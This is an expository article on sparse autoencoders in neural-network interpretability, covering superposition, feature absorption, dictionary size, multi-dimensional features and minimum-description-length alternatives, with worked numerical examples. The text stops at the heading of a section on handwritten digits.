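# Alternatives to sparse activations as the simplicity assumption in decomposing neural networks

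## What the sparse-activation assumption says

A neural network turns its input, such as text or an image, into lists of numbers. It multiplies those lists by tables of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and repeats this layer after layer to produce an output. We can inspect every number in this process, but we learn very little from the numbers alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain them by breaking a trained network into parts small enough to understand one at a time, then working out how the parts combine.

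The same network can be broken into parts in endlessly many ways, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. The most common rule, per-activation sparsity, prefers the set of parts that explains each activation vector with the fewest active parts. An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes one input, such as a token (a word or a piece of a word). Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) put this assumption into practice. Some researchers instead count bits, some judge parts by their effect on the network's output, and some split the weights instead of the activations. Each of these alternatives keeps some of the assumptions behind SAEs and drops the rest.

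### Why single neurons will not do

The obvious parts to try are neurons, the individual entries of an activation vector. Some have a clear meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

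A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

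Elhage and colleagues point to two pieces of mathematics that make it plausible that large networks also represent more features than they have dimensions. First, a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using them causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. If features are rare, few of them are present together and the interference stays small. Second, rarity makes the compression easier to undo. A vector can't in general be reconstructed from a projection into fewer dimensions, but compressed sensing shows that it often can be if it had few nonzero entries.

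A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two features, each aligned with a different neuron, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. A search for features therefore has to consider every direction, not just those aligned with neurons, and if superposition is present, it has to allow for more feature directions than dimensions.

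### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, usually far more than the activation vector has entries. Each direction is a latent, which on a given input is either inactive or active with some positive strength.

The encoder comes first. It multiplies the activation vector x by a learned matrix U, adds a learned offset b, and applies the ReLU:

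z = ReLU(Ux + b)

The code z contains one number for each latent, and in a well-trained SAE nearly all of these numbers are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, plus a fixed offset c:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the matrix, the offsets and the directions to make this loss small on average over a great many activation vectors:

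loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. Every direction must have length one. Otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions in proportion, which would push the penalty toward zero without changing the reconstruction.

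*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. In a worked example, Shi and colleagues place the three directions at 120 degrees to each other, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder measures how far x points along each direction, with all offsets at zero. If green is present with strength 2, then x is (−1, 1.73), and the measurements are −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue. The ReLU removes the negative values, which are pure interference, and leaves the code (0, 2, 0). The decoder turns this code back into x exactly.

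Other codes reconstruct x just as well as that one. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths, as in (1, 3, 1) or (5, 7, 5), leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The penalty is lowest for the first code, whose strengths sum to 2, compared with 5 and 17 for the other two.

Suppose red is present with strength 2 and green with strength 1, so that x is (1.5, 0.87). The code (2, 1, 0) rebuilds x exactly, with strengths that sum to 3. The code (1.5, 0, 0) uses only one latent but leaves a squared error of 0.75. At λ = 0.1 the two losses are 0.3 and 0.9, so the two-latent code is better. At λ = 1 they are 3 and 2.25, so the one-latent code is better. λ therefore sets how much accuracy is given up for sparsity. The whole scheme depends on features being rare. If all three colours are present at equal strength, x is zero, exactly as when none is present, and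 no method can tell the two cases apart.

The simple encoder above returns (1.5, 0, 0) for the red-and-green case at any λ, because red's overlap with green cancels the green measurement. Classical sparse coding would instead search for the best code for each input. An SAE replaces this search with a single pass through a learned encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how this gains speed but loses some precision. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because SAEs scale to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a more powerful method might find features that the network itself cannot access. Exact recovery of a sparse code is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it, and the network is surely not solving such a problem.

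Many recent SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as common. The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly, and no penalty applies to the strength of their activations. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

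However sparsity is enforced, it is usually measured by L0, the average number of active latents per input. L0 is hard to train on directly because a count changes in whole steps, which leaves gradient descent, a method that works by small adjustments, with no slope to follow. The L1 sum is a tractable substitute. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites a public SAE for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. The SAE's dictionary holds 25,000 latents and its L0 is 65, so about 0.26% of the dictionary is active on a typical token.

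### The penalty as a prior

The L1 penalty also corresponds exactly to a prior in probability theory, meaning a belief about the latents held before seeing any data.

Suppose that activation vectors come about in the following way. Some process draws a strength for each latent, adds up the directions in those proportions, and then adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every entry. Given a code z, the probability of observing x is then proportional to

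exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose further that each strength follows a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|/s). This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall away more slowly than a Gaussian's, so it describes quantities that are usually tiny and occasionally large. The number s sets how large. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the observed x is proportional to the product of the two expressions. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign gives

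−log p(z | x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)/s + constant

Multiplying through by 2σ² turns the right-hand side into the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²/s. The code that minimises the loss is therefore the most probable code under a Laplace prior. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (Velychko, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) presents this combination of Laplace prior and Gaussian noise as the standard probabilistic model of sparse coding. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any penalty corresponds to a prior under which a code's probability falls exponentially as its penalty rises.

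On this reading, it makes sense that λ rises when the data are noisier or the strengths are believed to be smaller, since both are reasons to distrust a small measurement. Only the right-hand half of the Laplace distribution applies to an ordinary SAE, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The most probable code often contains many exact zeros because the distribution's peak has a sharp corner at zero, even though a random draw from the distribution is almost never exactly zero.

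The prior also treats the codes of different tokens as independent, because the penalty is a sum over tokens and a sum in the loss corresponds to a product of probabilities. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for text, the SAE objective treats each token's code as independent of the codes before it and assumes that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position. Its argument also covers hard constraints such as TopK. Mencattini and colleagues make the corresponding point about images, where shuffling the patches along with their codes leaves the loss unchanged.

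### From photographs to language models

The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether a preference for sparse codes could explain how certain cells in the visual cortex respond to images. They learned 192 basis functions, their term for dictionary directions, from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten nature photographs. The training minimized the sum of squared error and a sparseness term. Most of the functions were small patches of oriented stripes, each at its own position and scale, and closely resembled the responses of real cells. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had not produced anything similar.

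Their main result used the penalty log(1 + x²), though they report that |x| gave qualitatively similar results. They also noted that the penalty can be read as the negative logarithm of a prior, here a Cauchy distribution. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) covers the case most relevant to superposition, where the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Several combinations of overlapping elements can then describe the same input, and sparseness is the criterion for choosing between them.

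*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses superposition to justify applying sparse dictionary learning to language models. It argues that superposition only helps a network if features are sparse, so it should be possible to recover the features by looking for directions that rebuild each activation vector from a sparse combination. Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning in 2021 to a language model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and Sharkey and colleagues had tried SAEs. Weeks after the 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues published results from dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron middle layer of a one-layer model. Shi and colleagues report that later dictionaries reached 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for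 Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What the method takes for granted

Several separate assumptions sit inside that short loss, and a researcher can give up one while keeping the others.

- Parts add linearly. The activation vector is a plain sum of contributions, with no interaction terms. Ayonrinde and colleagues ask for the same property at the level of explanations and call it independent additivity: understanding a group of latents should amount to understanding each one separately. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has over 300 million pairs, so nobody could study them jointly.
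- Each part is one direction. A latent can vary in strength but it always points the same way. Elhage and colleagues defend this on the ground that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it lies along a direction.
- Few parts are active on any one input. Peng and colleagues give the intuition: all the text on the internet spans a vast number of concepts, while a single sentence contains very few.
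- The activation vector itself must be rebuilt, as measured by squared error. What later layers do with the vector plays no part in training. Bricken and colleagues saw a use for this, since it left the effects on the model's output free to serve as an independent check on the features they found.
- One layer at a time. Each SAE trains on activation vectors from a single place in the network.
- Dictionary size costs nothing. The loss contains no term for the number of latents, and a silent latent adds zero to the penalty. The width of the dictionary is a setting that the researcher picks, separate from the unknown number of features in the network.

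Additivity, single directions and sparsity together are close to the linear representation hypothesis. Mencattini and colleagues formalize it as the claim that each activation vector is approximately a combination of at most k dictionary directions, that there are far more directions than dimensions, and that no two directions overlap by more than a small amount.

### Four choices in any decomposition

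An SAE is one way of settling four matters that every decomposition of a network has to settle somehow.

| Choice | In an SAE | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What object to split | Activation vectors at one layer | What a layer computes; activations across several layers or models; the weights |
| What to preserve | The activation vector | The layer's output; the network's final output |
| What to count as cost | Active latents per input | Bits needed to transmit the explanation; weight components in use per input |
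| What form a part may take | One direction with a variable strength | A direction to read from and another to write to; a piece of a weight matrix |

Some methods change a single row. An end-to-end SAE still splits activation vectors into directions and penalizes active latents, but it trains on the network's final output after the reconstructed vector replaces the original. Other methods change two rows together. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so each part needs two directions, because the input and output are in different spaces. Decomposing weights instead of activations is a more drastic change. Each part is then a set of weights, but the penalty can still be the number of parts used on each input.

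## Where counting active features picks the wrong dictionary

The argument for per-activation sparsity assumes that the features a network represents are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any input. It also assumes that, when features are sparse, the dictionary made of those features is the one that reconstructs activation vectors accurately with the fewest active latents. This second assumption can fail even when the features are sparse.

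Mathematics only partly supports choosing the dictionary with the fewest active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a 2003 theorem by Donoho and Elad that assumes the dictionary is known. The theorem shows that if a vector's code is sparse enough, every other exact code for that vector uses more entries. How sparse the code must be depends on how much the dictionary's directions overlap. But an SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and two of the guarantees the paper cites for that harder problem cover only complete dictionaries. These have as many directions as dimensions, so the guarantees don't apply to superposition, which involves more features than dimensions.

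### A general feature with gaps in it

Suppose one feature is present on 30% of inputs, and a more specific one is present on 10%, always together with the first. "Starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are related in this way. A dictionary with one latent for each feature, active exactly when that feature is present, has an L0 of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

Now suppose we change the specific latent's direction to the sum of both features' directions, and make the general latent inactive whenever the specific one is active. The general latent is then active on 20% of inputs and the specific one on 10%, so L0 falls to 0.3. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so counting active features picks the second, even though its "starts with S" latent is inactive on a word that starts with S.

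Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that the L1 penalty pushes an SAE toward it. Take two features at right angles, f₁ (general) and f₂ (specific), and a number δ that runs from 0 (honest latents) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent measures along f₁ − δf₂ and adds f₁ to the reconstruction. The specific latent measures along f₂ and adds f₂ + δf₁. When both features are present, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

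(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is correct for every δ. If both features occur together with probability p and the general one occurs alone with probability q, the expected sum of strengths is

p(2 − δ) + q

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the L1 penalty falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.3 as δ rises. L0 stays at 0.4 until δ reaches 1 and the general latent switches off, so the gradient that pushes δ up comes from the L1 penalty. The proof lets the specific latent's direction vector grow longer than one. Rescaling it to length one raises the L1 penalty at full absorption to about 0.34, still below 0.4.

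SAEs do learn this solution. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on synthetic vectors built from four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific latent and still recovered the two unrelated features. Absorption was milder when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, with the general latent responding to joint inputs at strength 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared with BatchTopK, which replaces the L1 penalty with a cap on the number of active latents across a batch, because using one latent for both features leaves room under the cap for another latent to reconstruct something else.

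The synthetic features were sparse and linear, each had one direction, and the dictionary was exactly the right size. The assumption that fails here is that a dictionary with fewer active latents is closer to the true features.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a feature whose correct behaviour is easy to check, the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then a new word. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for one direction per letter, on the activation vectors at the new word. They then compared each probe with the best-matching latent in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE matched the probes' accuracy.

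One latent in a layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 means no misses or false alarms). It did not activate on "short", but a latent for variants of "short" did. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S" (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction.

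An ablation experiment provides good evidence that "starts with S" is a feature the network uses, and not just the researchers' own category. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for S, relative to other letters, far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had subtracted the probe direction from it, so the model was using the absorbed component to name the letter.

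To measure how common absorption is, "A is for Absorption" counts a case only if the probe got the letter right, every main latent for that letter was silent, and a single other latent aligned with the probe had a clearly dominant effect when ablated. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and others trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent only weakens. The method also doesn't work past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token's position.

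*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts as well as first letters. It also reports a fractional score that can detect weakened latents as well as inactive ones.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a formula for when a dictionary should merge a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, into a single "fruit" direction. Suppose k members of the family are present at once, and each one's direction is the shared direction plus its own part of length α. One latent per member costs λk with no error. A single shared latent costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the lost details. The two costs are equal at

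λ = α²k / (k − 1)

With two members present and α² = 0.5, merging is cheaper once λ exceeds 1. With one member present, it's never cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues also call this merging absorption, but it is nearly the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues found. Merging removes the specific latents, whereas in the first-letter experiments they remain and take over part of the general latent's role. The formula predicted the behavior of small trained SAEs fairly well, with the switch occurring close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. On held-out families, the geometry of the dictionary followed the predicted ordering, with rank correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. However, Zhang and colleagues developed this geometric measure after finding that family size dominated their preregistered measure.

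### Demanding more sparsity than the features have

Absorption lowers L0 without reducing accuracy. Setting L0 below the number of features present causes a different problem.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for two features at right angles and an SAE that can use only one latent per input. In their example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and each has strength 1. A latent pointing along the first feature reconstructs the first group exactly but misses the second feature whenever it occurs, so the squared error averages 0.4. A latent pointing halfway between the two features leaves an error of 0.5 on the first group and none on the second, so mixing the features halves the average error to 0.2. If the SAE can move both of its latents, it can point one along the first feature and the other along the sum of the two, and make no error.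 This is absorption again, because the second feature never occurs without the first.

The mixing doesn't require such a strict hierarchy. In a larger experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 features with random correlations and an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE added features to each other's latents if they tended to occur together and subtracted them if they tended not to. By their reasoning, a latent for French poetry in a language model might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

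The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Better training would not have helped. In a five-feature version with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct dictionary moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8. In the 50-feature version, raising L0 to the correct value did not fully fix an SAE that had started with L0 too low.

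Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values, then tested how well a few latents from each SAE performed on more than 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, but many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The figure of 200 is a rough guide that depends on the tasks. In the first-letter experiments, latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. There may also be no single right value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents had become cleaner than at 200 while others had started to mix features.

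Sparsity fails less severely here than under absorption. The features are still sparse, but pushing L0 as low as possible produces the wrong dictionary. The second premise is about the sparsest *accurate* dictionary, and at an L0 of 5 neither candidate is accurate. At the true L0, the SAE learns the right dictionary. This looks more like a tuning error than a flaw in the principle, although the standard comparison encourages the error.

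A dictionary that is too narrow can produce similar mixtures. In one experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), an SAE without enough latents for two correlated features mixed them when the L1 coefficient was 0.001 but not when it was 0.1. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both correctly.

### No natural dictionary size

Widening a dictionary is the obvious remedy if narrow ones mix features, but it's hard to say how wide it should be. As a dictionary grows, narrower latents tend to replace broad ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a problem in itself, since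 both latents are easy to recognize and the finer division may be more useful. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a latent for punctuation splits into separate ones for commas, periods and question marks. This leaves no latent for punctuation in general, which may be the category the network uses.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether larger dictionaries eventually settle on a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Latents that improved reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that worsened it duplicated information already there. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657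 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some features altogether, so larger dictionaries do more than split the features of smaller ones.

Leask and colleagues illustrate a problem with larger dictionaries using a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. L0 therefore favours the nine, even though "blue square" contains nothing beyond "blue" and "square". With ten colours and ten shapes, L0 would favour 100 latents over 20.

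To find out whether real latents are combinations like this, they trained a second SAE on the directions of a first. It described each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary using about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. They then gave a language model only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdowns are clearly meaningful, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain something beyond its listed parts.

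Counting active features fails here because the loss doesn't penalize the extra latents that make each code shorter. It also doesn't indicate how large the dictionary should be. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the number of latents grew from 3,072 to 98,304, while the reconstruction error kept falling. They conclude that no single size is correct, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. One reason to consider description length is that a rule that counts bits can penalize dictionary size.

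### Dense and multi-dimensional features

In the examples so far, the underlying features were sparse and each had a single direction, but neither has to be true of a real network.

Many trained SAEs contain dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens despite the pressure toward sparsity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of them reflect something in the network rather than being artifacts of training. They found that dense latents tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. We would expect such pairs if the network represents a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's strength can't go below zero, so each sign needs its own latent.

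They also removed the directions that the dense latents cover and trained new SAEs on what was left. This suppressed new dense latents, which should have appeared if training produced them regardless of the data. Some of the dense latents had identifiable functions, such as tracking position in the text, marking parts of speech or regulating how uncertain the model's prediction is. The first premise is false for features like these, because they are in use most of the time and a penalty on active latents wrongly counts against them.

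Other features may be sparse but need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes only the single-direction part of the linear representation hypothesis and leaves the sparse sum in place. The days of the week are a known example, since a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructs them as points around a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes the more general assumption as

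x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the matrix Sᵢ holds the feature's directions. Most of the fᵢ are still zero on any one input.

A circle of radius one shows what an ordinary SAE does with such a feature. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. Twelve latents spaced evenly around the circle can approximate each point with only one active, at an average squared error of about 0.02. If the loss adds a penalty λ for each active latent, the twelve latents have a lower average loss than the four when λ exceeds that error. With 24 latents, the error drops to about 0.006. For any positive λ, a large enough dictionary that splits the circle into pieces has a lower average loss than the four latents that reconstruct it exactly.

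*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that SAEs trained on a toy circle lower their loss slightly by tiling it with latents, and warns that these latents may come at the expense of rarer features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar tiling in SAEs trained on real activations. Each latent responds to one small region of a curved shape, and the shape is visible only in the whole group. A researcher who studies the latents one by one could see a dozen unrelated detectors where the network has a single continuous quantity. The assumption that each feature is one-dimensional fails here, and the objective doesn't penalize the extra latents because it ignores dictionary size.

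### What defenders of SAEs can say

A defender of SAEs can accept most of these results. Peng and colleagues observe that enforcing sparsity often produces latents that capture atomic concepts, and they recommend SAEs for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A latent with gaps can still be useful for this. Someone who finds the "starts with S" latent learns that the network represents first letters, even though the latent misses "short". Gaps matter much more if the latent has to be a reliable detector. Chanin and colleagues give the examples of bias and deceptive behaviour, where a user would need to know that the latent covers every case.

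Leask and colleagues take a similarly practical view and suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. This is reasonable advice for finding or steering concepts, but following it means giving up the hope that the dictionary lists the network's own parts.

Researchers can address some of these failures while keeping the sparsity assumption, by raising an L0 that is too low or widening a dictionary that is too narrow. In the 50-feature experiment, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the correct L0 across a wide range of penalty strengths.

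Absorption is harder to fix. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE wasn't enough to remove it. Matryoshka SAEs are trained with small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that the innermost latents learn the most general directions. Zhang and colleagues cite the SAEBench benchmark, where these designs did best at moderate L0. Matryoshka SAEs still limit the number of active latents, but they add a separate preference for general features, which that limit alone doesn't create.

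## Counting bits instead of active features: minimum description length

L0 counts the latents that are active on an input, regardless of how many the dictionary contains. The number of bits needed to describe the activations depends on both numbers. Suppose a sender wants a receiver to rebuild an activation vector from a dictionary they share. The sender has to specify which latents are active, which takes more bits when the dictionary is larger, and how strong each one is. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, we prefer the explanation that takes the fewest bits to transmit among those that fit the data equally well.

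### Two-part codes

*The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) dates the principle to a 1978 paper by Rissanen and names a 2007 textbook by Grünwald as the major reference. In the simplest version, the sender transmits a model and then whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the data:

total bits = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

Take 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Spending one bit on each flip costs 1,000 bits. But an ideal code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an event of probability p, so common events get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords. The average cost of a flip is then the entropy,

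H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

which is 0.469 bits for p = 0.1. The sender can spend perhaps 10 bits on stating the probability and 469 on the flips. A "model" that simply listed every flip would leave nothing to send in the second part, but it would itself cost 1,000 bits. Memorizing the data therefore gains nothing, as long as the sender pays for both parts.

Every probability distribution defines a code, so a prior does too. The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, so it is already a kind of bit count, but it leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

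Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the two-part version "crude" and explains why it needs refining for practical use. One difficulty is that the two-part version doesn't specify which code to use for the model, so the same model can have a short description under one code and a long one under another.

Researchers in signal processing applied MDL to dictionaries well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) argues that a useful model must produce codes shorter than a trivial description of the data, and that the code length must include the effect of rounding. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) counts the bits needed to describe the reconstruction error, the coefficients and the dictionary, so minimizing the total determines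 the number of dictionary entries, which doesn't have to be set in advance.

In a May 2023 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers similarly wondered whether a neural network's features could be defined as "the simplest factorization of the activations". If the matrix of activations is a sparse code multiplied by a dictionary, one can add up the information in both. A larger dictionary takes more information to specify but allows a sparser code, which takes less, so the total might be lowest at the right dictionary size. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, the total did dip in synthetic experiments when the dictionary had the correct number of features.

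### The bit count of a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues developed the idea for SAEs in a paper for a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on compression. The code z goes to the receiver for every activation vector, and the decoder goes once. If L0 latents are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, then the cost per vector is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Naming one of D latents takes log₂ D bits if all latents are equally common. When some are more common than others, a code that gives the common ones shorter names uses fewer bits on average.

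They apply this to the GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, using 7 bits for each strength. This is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, since strengths are never negative. They compare it with two extremes. The first is to send all 768 components of the activation vector. The second is to use a "one-hot" dictionary with an entry for every possible activation vector, so exactly one latent is active each time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE was trained on sequences of 128, so they give this dictionary 50,257¹²⁸ entries. Specifying one entry takes 128 × log₂(50,257), or about 1,999 bits.

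| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE code | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The activation vector itself | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One-hot code, as published | 7 × 1,999 | 13,993 |
| One-hot code, by the formula | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The published one-hot figure comes from multiplying two terms, 1,999 and 7, that the formula adds. An author confirmed this when a reader asked about it under the forum version of the paper, and added that 1,999 bits would still be more than the SAE's 1,405. The SAE does still need the fewest bits of the three. But with the terms added, the one-hot code needs about 43% more bits than the SAE instead of ten times as many, and its total falls from well above that of the raw vector to well below it.

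The raw vector's entries can be negative, so they should take 8 bits each, or 6,144 bits in total, which favors the SAE. But the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair.

A rough estimate suggests that the large saving in the table comes mostly from accepting the SAE's error. If the entries are Gaussian and the error is spread evenly over them, knowing the reconstruction saves ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits, on each entry the sender has to correct. This saves about 1,470 bits over 768 entries, barely more than the 1,405 bits the code takes. Under these assumptions, an SAE code plus corrections is hardly shorter than an efficient code for the raw entries.

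### Who pays for the dictionary

The figures above do not include the bits needed to send the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by assuming a large dataset, since the sender transmits the decoder only once, however many activation vectors follow. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary SAE. A dictionary of 25,000 directions with 768 entries each, at 8 bits an entry, takes about 154 million bits, or 0.15 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens.

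The assumption fails when the dictionary grows with the data, as the one-hot dictionary does. Suppose it has an entry for each distinct activation vector in a dataset of a billion tokens. Naming an entry takes only 30 bits, compared with the SAE's 1,405, so memorization wins easily if the decoder isn't counted. But each entry adds 6,144 bits to the decoder and is used only once, so counting the decoder brings the total to about 6,174 bits per token, slightly worse than sending the vectors directly. Memorization loses in the published comparison only because that comparison gives an entry to every possible sequence, and nearly all of those sequences will never be written.

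For dictionaries of ordinary size, the description length given by the formula grows only slightly with width. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the index of each active latent. For the GPT-2 SAE, each active latent would take 22.6 bits instead of 21.6, so doubling would shorten the total description if it lowered L0 from 65 to 62 without increasing the error.

A stronger penalty would count every dictionary entry used anywhere in the dataset. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) does something like this by replacing the L1 penalty with one based on an L∞ norm, which depends on the largest value instead of the sum. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the resulting dictionary concentrated its use on fewer entries than an L1 dictionary and reconstructed the images more accurately at the sparser settings. The paper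 presents this as a shorter total description.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

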